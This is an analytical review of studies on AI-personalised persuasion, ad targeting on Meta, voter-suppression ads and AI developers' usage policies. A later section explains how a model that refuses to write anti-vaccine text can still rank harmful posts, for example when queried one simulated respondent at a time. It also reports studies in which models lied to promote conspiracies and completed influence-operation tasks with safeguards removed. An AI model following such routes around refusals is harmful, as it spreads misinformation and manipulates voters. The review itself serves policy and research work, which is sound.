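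Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found broader benefits in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. In seven studies with 1,788 people in total, they compared messages tailored by ChatGPT with messages that were not personalised. Tailoring to personality, political ideology or moral values made messages on several subjects more influential. Comparing tailored messages with unpersonalised ones gives better evidence for targeting than comparing matched and mismatched ads. But the studies averaged only about 255 people each, and messages that are rated higher don't always change more opinions.

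The later conversation trials tested moral reframing, a related technique that presents an argument in terms of the listener's own values. It was significantly less persuasive than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

### How a small effect becomes 2,490 people

Simchon and colleagues estimated in a simulation that ads perfectly matched to people's openness would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000 than ads with the median mismatch. They counted a rating above 3 as persuasion. Compared with the worst possible match, a perfect match would persuade 11,405 more.

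A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If the openness of people and of ads both follow a bell curve, the median mismatch is about 0.95 standard deviations. Removing it raises ratings by 0.95 × 0.07, or about 0.067 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point and are centred on the cutoff, the share above the cutoff rises by

$$0.40 \times 0.067 \approx 0.027$$

or about 2,700 people in 100,000. (The height of the bell curve at its centre is 0.40.) Everyone's rating has risen by less than a tenth of a point, and the people counted as persuaded are those who were already just below 3.

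The result therefore depends on the cutoff the researchers choose. With a cutoff of 4, the same change in ratings would add only about 1,600 people. The result also depends on who or what writes the ads. With ChatGPT's coefficient of 0.03 and a cutoff of 3, the number falls to about 1,100.

The advantage of matching also depends on what the campaign would send without targeting. If it sent everyone a single ad with average openness, the median mismatch would be about 0.67 instead of 0.95, and the number of extra people persuaded by perfect matching would fall from about 2,490 to 1,760. Testing several ads and sending everyone the strongest could reduce the advantage further.

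The simulation also assumes that the campaign knows everyone's personality, has a perfectly matching ad for each person and gets everyone to read theirs. Participants in the studies had answered 12 questions about their openness, which voters don't do for campaigns. Companies can infer personality from online behaviour, but any errors would reduce the gain.

Campaigns care more about opinions than ratings. Simchon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the two correlated at 0.41. If the whole correlation is causal, raising the rating by one standard deviation changes opinion by 0.41 standard deviations. Perfect matching would then move opinion by about 0.7 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, or by 0.3 points with ChatGPT's ads. By this rough conversion, the benefit of matching personality is close to the 0.43 points that personal data added in the conversation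 trials.

### A debate opponent with personal data

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Ribeiro, Gallotti and West, 2025) reported a much larger advantage. Participants debated political issues with another person or with GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal data about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people.

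The 81.2% figure is an increase in the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81.2% more people. If a human debater succeeded half the time, odds 81.2% higher would mean that GPT-4 succeeded 64% of the time. If the human succeeded 20% of the time, GPT-4 would succeed 31% of the time.

The comparison also changes two things at once, since GPT-4 replaces a human debater and also has personal data. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. Salvi and colleagues ran both kinds of debate, but probably with too few people to measure the difference well. If about 150 people debated each version, and each either moved towards GPT-4's side or didn't, an increase of less than about 57% in the odds of moving would usually not be statistically significant.

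Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined this experiment with six other studies, totaling 17,422 participants. On average, models were almost exactly as persuasive as humans, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, or half a point on a 100-point scale like the one above. But results varied widely between studies, and only the debate experiment used personal data, so the meta-analysis can't show whether personal data generally helps. It does show that GPT-4's large advantage over human debaters was unusual.

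### Appeals for real money

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) measured donations as well as ratings. They gave each participant a ten-cent bonus to keep or divide among six cancer charities. Each charity had a short social media post written by either a person or GPT-4.5. The post was either general, tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, or tailored to someone different.

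In the first study, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more money than general ones. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for general posts and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones. The difference between tailored and general posts was statistically significant but amounted to only about a quarter of a cent.

Both studies used the same GPT-4.5 posts, but the human writers changed. In the second study, ordinary Americans wrote the tailored posts for people like themselves and competed for a prize. Their posts may have produced some of the new advantage, although the benefit of tailoring did not differ significantly between human and GPT-4.5 posts. Because the bonus was fixed, the experiment mainly measured which charity received the money. It doesn't show that a charity would raise more by tailoring all its appeals.

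### Why the experiments disagree

Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* reports that individualised messages have generally done better than generic ones, but that studies of personalised persuasion often differ in important ways. Teeny and Matz have developed a framework for comparing these studies.

| Study | Personal data | Format | Compared with | Outcome | Did the data help? |
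|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics and politics | Message | Message without data | Opinion | No |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics and politics | Message | General message | Opinion | No clear gain |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions, reasons and demographics | Conversation | Conversation without data | Opinion | By 0.43 points |
| Simchon and colleagues | Openness | Ad | Mismatched ad | Rating of the ad | Slightly |
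| Matz and colleagues | Personality, ideology or values | Message | Message without personalisation | Mainly ratings | Yes |
| Salvi and colleagues | Personal data about the opponent | Debate | Human debater | Opinion | Not separable from the effect of using GPT-4 |
| Caffier and colleagues | Demographics, politics and religiosity | Short post | General post | Donations | In one of two studies |

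**Ratings and opinions.** People can recognise that a message suits them without changing their minds. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, people who read correctly tailored messages were 4.3 points more likely than those who read general ones to say that the message would most persuade someone somewhat like them. Yet the tailored messages did not change opinions more. Tailoring can also have an effect that ratings don't show. In the second donation study, people rated GPT-4.5's tailored posts no higher than its general ones, although tailored posts as a whole raised more money. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and personality in conversations about charity affected trust and empathy but didn't consistently change donations.

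In the same donation study, people rated GPT-4.5's tailored posts at 4.93 out of 7, its general posts at 4.94 and its wrongly tailored posts at 4.55. The
 gap between tailored and wrongly tailored posts comes entirely from the harm done by a bad match, so comparing only those two would wrongly suggest that tailoring works. This probably explains more of the disagreement than anything else, because it also accounts for the NATO result and for part of the benefit that Simchon and colleagues found.

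Personal data has more room to help when a model writes a single message than when it holds a conversation. In a conversation, even a model that starts with no data learns about people from what they say. Someone who objects to a policy's cost, for example, will usually mention it within a turn or two. The conversation is therefore already partly personalised, and personal data collected beforehand adds less. A single message can't adjust to the reader's replies, so data can help more, but the model also can't correct a wrong guess.

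There is only weak evidence that personality is more useful than demographics for tailoring messages. It might be, because personality affects which tone and framing a person likes, whereas people of the same age and sex may share little else. Matz and colleagues found benefits from tailoring to political ideology as well as to personality, but Hackenburg and Margetts found none from ideology or any other trait. Their disagreement about ideology suggests that the results differ mainly because of what each study measured or what it compared the tailored messages with. A fair test would use both demographic and personality data to write messages on the same issue, compare them with a pretested general message and measure opinions.

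### A small gain and the risk of a wrong guess

Personal data adds a little under half a point to a language model's persuasive effect, according to the conversation trials, which give the most precise estimate. The donation studies are consistent with a small benefit that appears in some samples but not others. In a live test on Meta's platforms, personalised ads did not significantly increase engagement (*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*). The benefit could still be larger for particular issues or with better models.

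Even a small gain could be worthwhile, since a model can tailor a message at almost no extra cost. But a campaign's data will be wrong about some people. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, messages based on false data were 3.1 points less persuasive than messages written with none. Suppose that correct data gains 0.43 points and false data loses 3.1. If the data is right for a share *p* of people, the average gain is

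$$0.43p - 3.1(1-p)$$

which is positive only when *p* is above 0.88. At 80% accuracy, a campaign would lose about 0.3 points by tailoring its messages.

This calculation combines two kinds of experiment, and the false data often included several wrong facts about the same person. A campaign that got only someone's age wrong would probably lose less. A chatbot would probably also lose less, because the person can correct it. Single messages carry the greatest risk and are also the cheapest to send.

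## Personalised advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

Meta largely decides who sees each ad on Facebook and Instagram by predicting how each user will react to it, whereas researchers chose who read each message in the experiments on tailored messages. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur, Roussillon and Goga, May 2026) tested paid ads on the two platforms that language models had written for women, men, young adults and older adults in the United Kingdom. Tailoring did not reliably increase engagement, but it did change who saw the ads.

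### How Meta decides who sees an ad

Instagram's help pages describe two stages. The advertiser first chooses an audience, by age, location or interests for example. Each time someone in that audience could see an ad, an automatic auction picks the one with the highest "total value". Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

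$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality}$$

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking or commenting. It depends partly on the user's past activity and partly on the ad's text, image and link.

Suppose an advertiser bids 20 cents for a response to an ad, and the ad has a quality score worth 1 cent. If Meta predicts a 10% chance that a particular woman will respond and an 8% chance that a particular man will, the ad is worth 3.0 cents in her auction and 2.6 cents in his. It would therefore beat a rival ad worth 2.8 cents in her auction but lose to it in his. In this way, a small difference in predictions can produce a large difference in audiences. That difference can also grow. If women don't click on an ad, the algorithm shows it to even fewer women, according to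 UBC Sauder, a Canadian business school.

Under a setting called Advantage+ audience, Meta treats the characteristics an advertiser asks for as suggestions, so it may show the ad to people who don't have them.

### 780 drafts and three ways to tailor them

The researchers began by asking GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Llama 3.1 model for ads promoting articles in the *Guardian* newspaper. Some drafts addressed their audience openly and others showed no tailoring at all, and more detailed prompts barely helped. The researchers therefore identified three methods that the models were already using, and requested each one separately:

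- **Tone.** The ad speaks in a way meant to suit the group, or names it. One ad for young adults opened with "Hey adventurers!"
- **Added themes.** The ad brings in ideas associated with the group that are not in the article, such as nostalgia for older adults.
- **Selective emphasis.** The ad picks out parts of the article that might interest the group, such as the physical challenge of a hike for men and the scenery for women.

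For each of 20 articles, each model wrote one ad per method for each group and one general ad, for a total of 780. GPT-4o then rated every ad from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness, faithfulness to the article and relevance to the audience. Ads with added themes scored highest for persuasiveness, at 2.98 on average, and ads with a changed tone scored lowest, at 2.79. The ads with added themes also scored lowest for faithfulness. Ads that used selective emphasis scored highest for faithfulness but lowest for relevance.

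Persuasiveness made up 60% of the final score and the other two qualities 20% each. The researchers used these scores to choose 13 ads for one article, about hiking the GR20 trail across Corsica. GPT-4o had written seven of the 13, so its scores may have been biased towards its own style. The tailoring was sometimes slight. The selective-emphasis ads for men and for women both began "Escape the mental grind" and then described the physical challenge of the trail.

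### Engagement with the ads

Each group's test compared five ads with the same photograph: the general ad, the three tailored ads and one with no text. Each ad had a budget of €20 a day for three days and reached between 482 and 816 people. Meta's testing tool divided the audience so that nobody saw more than one version. The table shows the percentage of people who liked, shared, saved, commented on or otherwise interacted with the ad, out of those it reached.

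| Group | No text | General | Tone | Added themes | Selective emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Young adults (18–24) | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Older adults (55+) | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

No method did best in every group. Ads with a tailored tone beat the general ad by 6 points among women and young adults but lost to it by 5 points among older adults. Each of these differences would be statistically significant on its own. But 12 comparisons between a tailored ad and the general one can be made from the table, and none of the differences remains significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons.

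The researchers' own analysis found that, compared with an ad with no text, a tailored tone significantly reduced engagement among older adults. The analysis pooled all four tests, so its result for older adults includes some who saw ads written for women or for men. In the test of ads written for older adults, the ad with a tailored tone did slightly better than the one with no text and worse than the general ad. It began "Fellow adventurers (55+)", and some readers may have disliked the reminder of their age. Obvious tailoring can also make an ad look AI-generated. A study of 16 billion ad impressions, summarised by the Technical University of Munich, found that AI-generated ads performed best when they didn't look AI-generated.

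Even a clear win in this test would not have shown that the winning ad's wording worked better. Meta's tool randomly assigns which version each user is eligible to see, but Meta then chooses which eligible users see it. Suppose that keen hikers engage with any ad for the article 30% of the time and other people 10% of the time. An ad shown to an audience that is 60% keen hikers will get 22% engagement, while an equally good ad shown to an audience that is 40% keen hikers will get 18%.

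Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured how often different versions of an ad reach different kinds of people in these tests. Several of them work for Meta and had access to its internal data. Across 181,890 tests, 22% of the differences in audience characteristics between versions were large enough to matter by a common standard. In tests that compared people eligible for an ad with a control group that could not see it, the figure was 0.16%. Audiences looked balanced only in a few tests that asked Meta to reach as many people as possible and kept everything but the ad the same. El Fraihi and colleagues asked Meta to maximise engagement, which depends more on the algorithm finding receptive people.

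They acknowledge the problem and present their results as a measure of how ads perform in practice. However, Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 published studies of this kind in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* and found that most were wrongly presented as randomised experiments.

The test also measured engagement, which doesn't show whether an ad persuaded anyone. Someone can comment on a political ad because it made them angry, or change their mind without interacting with it. An ad for a travel article doesn't try to change anyone's opinion, so this test can't show whether tailoring would help a campaign win votes. Each method was also tested with only one short text per group, and another "tone" ad might have done much better or worse.

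The researchers argue that Meta's system favoured the tailored ads even though users did not, because tailored ads usually cost less per engagement and did better in Meta's simulations of which ad would be cheapest. This evidence is weak because the savings over the general ad were mostly one or two cents, and in every group the ad that did best in the simulations also had the highest engagement. Meta's system may simply have favoured the ads that people responded to.

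### Choosing ads by a rating or a survey

A campaign that wants to avoid a live test could ask a model to rate its ads, or ask people which ones they like. The researchers had GPT-4o score the ads and also surveyed 200 people from each group, who chose which of the general ad and the three tailored ones they would be most likely to engage with. The table shows which ad each method would have selected, with its actual engagement on Meta in brackets.

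| Group | GPT-4o's top score | Survey's choice | Best text ad on Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | General (21%) | General (21%) | Tone (27%) |
| Men | Selective emphasis (21%) | General (22%) | Added themes (24%) |
| Young adults | General (20%) | General (20%) | Tone (26%) |
| Older adults | General (19%) | Added themes (20%) | Added themes (20%) |

The text GPT-4o rated highest did not perform best in any of the four groups, and it performed worst among women and young adults. Averaged over the groups, GPT-4o's choices got 20.3% engagement and the survey's got 20.8%, while picking one of the four texts at random would have got 21.7%. These gaps could be due to chance, but the results give a campaign no reason to trust either method to choose between good drafts. The ratings might still be useful for rejecting bad drafts, but this test can't show that because every ad had already scored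 well.

In the survey, 40% of men said they would be most likely to engage with the general ad, and only 8.5% chose the one with a tailored tone. On Meta, the two ads got 22% and 20%. The gap is partly explained by the forced choice, which shows how many people prefer an ad, not how much they prefer it. If everyone were slightly more likely to engage with one ad, all of them would choose it. People in the survey also compared four texts side by side, whereas a Facebook user sees one while scrolling past. Meta also selects who sees each ad, so some of the gap may come from differences in audience rather than from people misjudging their own behaviour.

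Older adults chose the ad with added themes (28%) about as often as the one with a tailored tone (27.5%), although on Meta the first did best of their four texts and the second did worst. When the survey asked what would appeal to people like them, 37.5% chose the tailored tone, but only 22.5% found it most appealing themselves. People can hold stereotypes about their own group too, so asking them what would appeal to it may be no safer than asking a model.

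A better way to rate ads is to learn from which ones people clicked. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to write ads. Meta took past cases in which an advertiser had tried several texts with the same image and audience settings, paired the texts, and recorded which one in each pair had the higher click rate. It used these pairs to train a second model to score texts, then trained the ad-writing model to produce texts that scored well.

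In a ten-week experiment, Jiang and colleagues randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either this model or one trained to imitate a set of selected ads. The new model raised the click rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 6.7%. The same relative gain on a 20% engagement rate would be 1.3 percentage points, and a test would need about 14,000 people per ad to detect it reliably. El Fraihi and colleagues' test could therefore have missed a gain that a large advertiser would value. However, Jiang and colleagues' model did not tailor ads to groups, and it may have raised clicks partly by writing texts that Meta shows to more responsive people.

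### Wording that changes the audience

El Fraihi and colleagues then tested whether wording alone could change who saw an ad. They made 30 identical copies of each tailored ad, ran each copy for 12 hours with a €10 budget, and let Meta show it to users of any age or sex in the United Kingdom. For comparison, they ran an ad with the same link and no text. The figures are median percentages across the 30 copies.

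| Ads written for | Share measured | No text | Tone | Added themes | Selective emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 62.7 | 54.4 | 58.9 | 58.7 |
| Men | Men | 62.7 | 64.2 | 62.4 | 61.9 |
| Young adults | Aged 18–24 | 40.9 | 41.1 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| Older adults | Aged 55+ | 14.1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 14.7 |

The ad that began "Women, escape the everyday!" reduced the share of men by 8.3 percentage points, so the share of women rose from about 37% to 46%, an increase of more than a fifth. Selective emphasis raised the share of young adults by 8.1 points. The paper reports these shifts as "up to 8%".

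Any text about a difficult hike might change an ad's audience, so comparing a tailored ad with one that has no text doesn't fully isolate the effect of tailoring. Comparing the two ads whose tone was tailored to women and to men avoids this problem, because both had short texts about the same trail. The audience was 54.4% male for the ad aimed at women and 64.2% male for the ad aimed at men.

For older adults, two of the three methods backfired, cutting their share of the audience by about 6 percentage points. The researchers conclude that when Meta doesn't associate a subject with a group, mentioning the group can't overcome that and may make matters worse. The wording may also have contributed. Both ads that backfired mentioned adventure, which Meta's models may associate with younger users, and the third didn't use the word.

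### Rules about whom an advertiser may choose

A rule against selecting an audience by sex or age would not have stopped any of these shifts, because the researchers didn't select an audience. European rules on political advertising restrict the use of personal data, but the researchers didn't need any data about users. The loophole is limited, since most people who saw the ad addressed to women were men. But a model can write hundreds of versions of an ad almost for free, and Meta reports the age and sex of the people each version reaches. An advertiser could keep the versions with the most skewed audiences and repeat the process.

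Audiences can also become skewed without anyone intending it. Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026), in *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, examined more than 110,000 ads from the 2024 European Parliament elections. Among ads that did not target by gender, men's share of the audience minus women's was 6.2 percentage points higher for populist parties than for other parties, after adjusting for content, age targeting and country. This means men's share was about 3 points higher. The data are observational, and the only adjustment for the ads' text was for positive, neutral or negative sentiment, so some of the difference may come from what the parties wrote.

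Some authorities have begun to hold Meta responsible for how it chooses who sees an ad. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's delivery of job ads discriminated by sex, although the ads used neutral wording and images, according to a lawyer interviewed in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026). In the United States, a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department removed options for targeting housing ads by legally protected characteristics and required Meta to reduce disparities in who receives them. Meta now raises or lowers an advertiser's bids when the audience for a housing ad differs too much from the mix of people eligible to see it. It has extended this system to job and credit ads, but not to political ones.

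Drift by gender is the difference in percentage points between the male share of an ad's views and the male share of eligible users, with each user weighted by how many ads they usually see. At least 91.7% of housing ads with 1,000 or more views must stay within 10 points. If half of the eligible users in the Corsica test had been men, the ad with no text would have exceeded that limit by almost 3 points, and the ad addressed to women would have stayed well within it. Wording aimed at one group can therefore make an audience either more or less balanced.

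Regulating delivery is also difficult. Imana and colleagues point out that the settlement counts views rather than people, so Meta could improve its figures by showing an ad repeatedly to the same few women. It could also improve them by showing the ad to men less often, without reaching any more women. When they ran pairs of identical ads with and without the system, the system reduced disparities, but the ads that used it reached fewer people for the same money. The outside reviewer who checks Meta's compliance receives no information about costs.

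## Choosing the most harmful message: the anti-vaccine test and model safeguards

Predictions that help advertisers choose their best ads could also help someone choose the most harmful message. Hewitt and colleagues tested this as part of their project on 70 survey experiments. They had GPT-4 predict how existing Facebook posts about vaccines would change people's intention to get vaccinated, then compared its predictions with the effects measured in experiments on real people. The predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.49. The five posts that GPT-4 ranked as most harmful had lowered vaccination intentions by an average of 2.77 points.

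A correlation of 0.49 is enough to be useful, although it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between posts. If the effects follow a bell curve, the worst 5% of posts are on average 2.06 standard deviations more harmful than the typical post. The 5% that GPT-4 ranks as most harmful would average 2.06 × 0.49, or about 1.0 standard deviation more harmful, which is about half of what a perfect ranking would achieve. GPT-4 chose its posts without seeing the measured effects, so luck didn't inflate the 2.77 points, as it would have if someone had picked the five posts with the worst measurements. However, the typical post may also have lowered intentions, in which case some of the 2.77 points isn't due to the ranking.

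The test chose a single set of five posts as the most harmful for the whole population and did not match posts to groups. GPT-4 predicted subgroup differences poorly in the same project, so it would probably have been much worse at choosing the most harmful post for each group.

### Why refusing to write harmful messages isn't enough

Developers train models to refuse some requests for harmful text. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write anti-vaccine messages and still help identify the most effective ones in an existing set. In a simulation, the model's output is an imaginary person's answer to a survey question, which couldn't itself put anyone off a vaccine.

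The user's purpose isn't clear from the request either. A health department deciding which rumours to rebut first needs the same ranking as someone who wants to spread them. If the user simulates one respondent at a time and sorts the results elsewhere, the model never receives a request for a ranking.

Refusals to write harmful text also vary between models. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Several leading models with their standard safeguards substantially increased belief in the theories, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. The experiments didn't test whether GPT-5.2 would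 also refuse to predict which conspiracy posts people would believe.

### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Persuasion is manipulative when it works by deceiving people, exploiting a weakness or hiding the persuader's aim. AI companies' rules for users cover all three methods. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, prohibits false information about elections, abusive practices that exploit someone's age, disability or economic situation, and concealing who sponsors a political message. Predicting how groups will react helps with some of these methods more than others.

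A model that ranks messages by their effect takes no account of whether they are true. Costello and colleagues found that true messages had no consistent advantage in their average effect on belief, so choosing the most persuasive message can't be relied on to favour the truth. Participants rated the model that promoted conspiracies as more informative than the one that argued against them, and came away trusting AI more. But arguing against a conspiracy produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of promoting one. Telling the model to give only accurate information also made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies. These results come from conversations and may differ for short posts.

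Predictions about groups matter most when a campaign exploits a weakness, because a group that is especially easy to frighten will respond much more strongly than others to a frightening message. A campaign could discover, without knowing why, that a message moves people in debt much more than others. But a large difference between groups doesn't always indicate a weakness. Older people may have good reason to respond more to a message about pensions, because they have more at stake. For now, models predict these differences badly, which limits the danger.

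A campaign can conceal its name or purpose without a model. Targeting makes concealment easier because people outside the chosen group never see the message and can't object to it. A model could also help fake accounts choose what to post. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions* (2026) tested how well simulated versions of Serbian participants predicted which posts the participants would like. The predictions scored 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That would mean about 65% of predictions were right if people liked half the posts and the model wrongly predicted likes as often as it missed them.

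The paper argues that thousands of such agents could have a significant combined effect even though each is unreliable. More agents do have more reach, since thousands of fake accounts can make an opinion look popular. But adding agents will improve their predictions less, because agents that run on the same model share many of its mistakes.

### Advertisements that discouraged voting

The vaccine test used surveys to measure people's intentions. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, by Kim, Dahlke, Song and Heinrich, is one of the few studies that link harmful targeted messages to people's later behavior. It covers Facebook ads in the 2016 US presidential election, which predates modern language models.

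About 13,500 Americans installed a tool that recorded every ad they saw in the six weeks before the election. The researchers looked for ads that urged people to boycott the election, misled them about voting, promoted a third-party candidate or attacked the candidate their side supported. They found 59,771, all from sponsors that had not reported their campaign activity to the federal authorities. Some came from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian disinformation operation. In one ad, it posed as an African American group and told people not to vote, using Facebook interests such as "Martin Luther King, Jr." to choose who saw the ad.

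Non-White people in closely contested states saw more of these ads than other people, especially if they lived in counties where most voting-age residents were minorities. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for income, education and party.

To estimate the effect on turnout, the researchers matched participants to official voting records. They then weighted the people who had seen none of these ads so that they resembled the exposed group on 35 characteristics, including past voting. Turnout was 65.89% among people who had seen the ads and 67.75% among those who hadn't, a difference of 1.86 percentage points. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 3.2 points. The differences were much larger in the groups the ads had targeted.

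| Group | Difference in turnout, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Everyone | −1.9 |
| People in closely contested states | −5.8 |
| Non-White people in those states | −7.5 |
| Non-White people in minority counties | −15 |
| Non-White people in minority counties of closely contested states | −17.3 |

The overall difference may well be real. It passed several checks, including one that used turnout in 2012, which the 2016 ads could not have affected. But nobody assigned the ads at random, and Facebook's system may have shown them to people who were already less likely to vote, for reasons the 35 characteristics don't capture.

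Two of the study's other comparisons also weaken the result. People who had seen the ads did not differ significantly in turnout from people who had seen no political ads. They voted at a somewhat lower rate than people who had seen only other political ads, but that difference wasn't significant either. Seeing other political ads was associated with higher turnout, so part of the 1.86 points may reflect ads that encouraged the comparison group to vote.

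The subgroup figures are the least certain. Some of these groups were small, and statistically significant differences in small samples tend to be exaggerated. The largest difference, 17.3 points, exceeds the 12-point gap in turnout between White and non-White Americans in 2016. The researchers also translate the overall difference into 4.7 million fewer votes. This is about 1.9% of the roughly 250 million adults in the country, so they counted every adult as having seen one of the ads.

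Even with these limits, the study is evidence that targeted messages can do harm outside surveys. The sponsors chose their audience from Facebook's ordinary list of interests and did not need simulated voters or detailed profiles.

### Inferring someone's politics from other subjects

A language model could make such profiles easier to obtain. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o and a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, could tell Republicans from Democrats by their online posts. The study used 3,511 members of a debating site who had stated their party and about 2,000 Reddit users. Each model read a person's texts separately, guessed the party and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then took the most common guess among each person's highest-confidence texts.

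The results are F1 scores, which are close to the share of correct guesses when the two groups are equal in size. Random guessing scores 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.80 for Reddit users and 0.69 for members of the debating site using only their non-political posts. It scored only 0.61 when given a single non-political text from a Reddit user. Posts about religion were nearly as informative as posts about politics, while posts about sport, music, fashion and films were less informative. The models also used cultural references that have become political, such as Taylor Swift and Tesla.

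Real voters would be harder to classify. Lee and colleagues identified the Reddit users' politics from their activity in two partisan communities, and chose people whose comments there were popular with fellow partisans. So the sample left out independents and people with little interest in politics, whom campaigns often most want to find. The posts were also public, so the results may not carry over to private conversations with a chatbot.

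Many American states already record voters' party, so guessing it from text matters more in other places and for people who post under a false name. It also matters for campaigns that use chatbots to exchange messages with voters, because the voters' replies give the campaigns more text to analyse. But a guess that is right 80% of the time may not be accurate enough for tailoring messages. In the earlier calculation based on Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, tailoring helped only if the data was right for at least 88% of people.

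### What simulation adds to testing on real people

Anyone who wants to find the most harmful message can already test messages on people. Swayable charges campaigns $2.50 per respondent, and Meta offers its own tools for comparing ads. A test on people also measures the actual effect, which a simulation may predict wrongly. A language model adds little for a well-funded operation comparing ten messages.

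The argument is weaker when there are many messages. In the earlier example of ten ads, a test had to cost about $500 per ad to match a model whose predictions correlated at 0.5 with the true effects. Testing 1,000 existing posts this way would cost $500,000, while a simulation might cost a few hundred dollars or less. Simulation therefore makes the most difference when someone is searching a large collection of posts, as in the vaccine test. *Persona-prompted LLM agents* also stresses that the method needs no training data and very little technical skill, so people who could never have run an experiment could use it.

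Speed matters most just before an election, when there may be no time to survey people about a false story or to rebut it.

Secrecy may be the most important difference between testing a message on a model and testing it on people. A survey company can refuse to run a test, and its participants can complain or tell a journalist. A trial ad on Facebook may reach someone whose screen researchers are recording, as happened in 2016. With a simulation, the public first sees the message when the campaign begins. The model's developer can still monitor what users do, unless they run the model on their own computers.

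### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allow

Developers' main safeguard is their terms of use, which differ considerably. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit political campaigning, election interference and attempts to discourage voting. They also prohibit manipulating people, exploiting their vulnerabilities and inferring sensitive facts about them. Under OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a campaign may use the company's models to summarise polls, analyse data and brainstorm slogans for a person to deliver. It may not use them to produce messages in bulk, or to assess which voter or audience should receive which message.

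Anthropic has moved in the other direction. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) broadly banned political campaigning. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) said the ban had also blocked policy research, civic education and political writing, and replaced it with narrower bans on deceptive or disruptive uses and on "voter and campaign targeting." According to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, the current policy took effect on 12 November 2026. It no longer has a clause about targeting voters.

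| Use | Does OpenAI prohibit it? | Does Anthropic prohibit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Discouraging people from voting | Yes | If it involves deception or intimidation |
| Choosing which voters receive which honest message | Yes | Not specifically |
| Sending honest campaign messages in bulk | Yes | Not if they are open about their source and use of AI |
| Inferring someone's politics from their posts | Yes | Not specifically, though it restricts profiling and surveillance |

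Anthropic's approach focuses on conduct that is wrong whatever technology a campaign uses. OpenAI's approach prevents more misuse, but it also stops an honest candidate from using its models to tell renters about a housing policy and farmers about a water policy.

The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy resembled Anthropic's current approach. It prohibited misleading claims about democratic processes or harmful health practices if they were meant to deceive, but had no general ban on political campaigning or targeting.

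None of these rules directly addresses the vaccine test. OpenAI defines campaigning as promoting or opposing a candidate, party or ballot measure, which a post about vaccines usually doesn't do. Its most specific rule about prediction covers matching messages to recipients, which models do badly. The test chose the same posts for everyone, which relies on a prediction models make well, and the rule restricts that less clearly. All three companies' general bans on deception or manipulation could cover someone who used the ranking to spread false claims, but the company would first have to find out what the ranking was for.

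Enforcement is easier to assess when users ask a model to write something harmful. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test with 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones, such as creating campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations about influence operations, which use fake personas or fabricated content to manipulate opinion, they responded appropriately 94% and 90% of the time, respectively. The company also tested whether its models could plan and run such an operation autonomously. With safeguards, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without them, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half. The published examples involve producing and spreading content, and don't include predicting which existing message would do the most harm.

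### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, included persuasion among four categories of risk to assess before releasing a model. A model that scored above "medium" in any category after safeguards could not be released. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and left it to usage policies, rules for the models' behaviour and investigations of misuse. The framework now focuses on severe harms that are, among other things, new and either immediate or irreversible.

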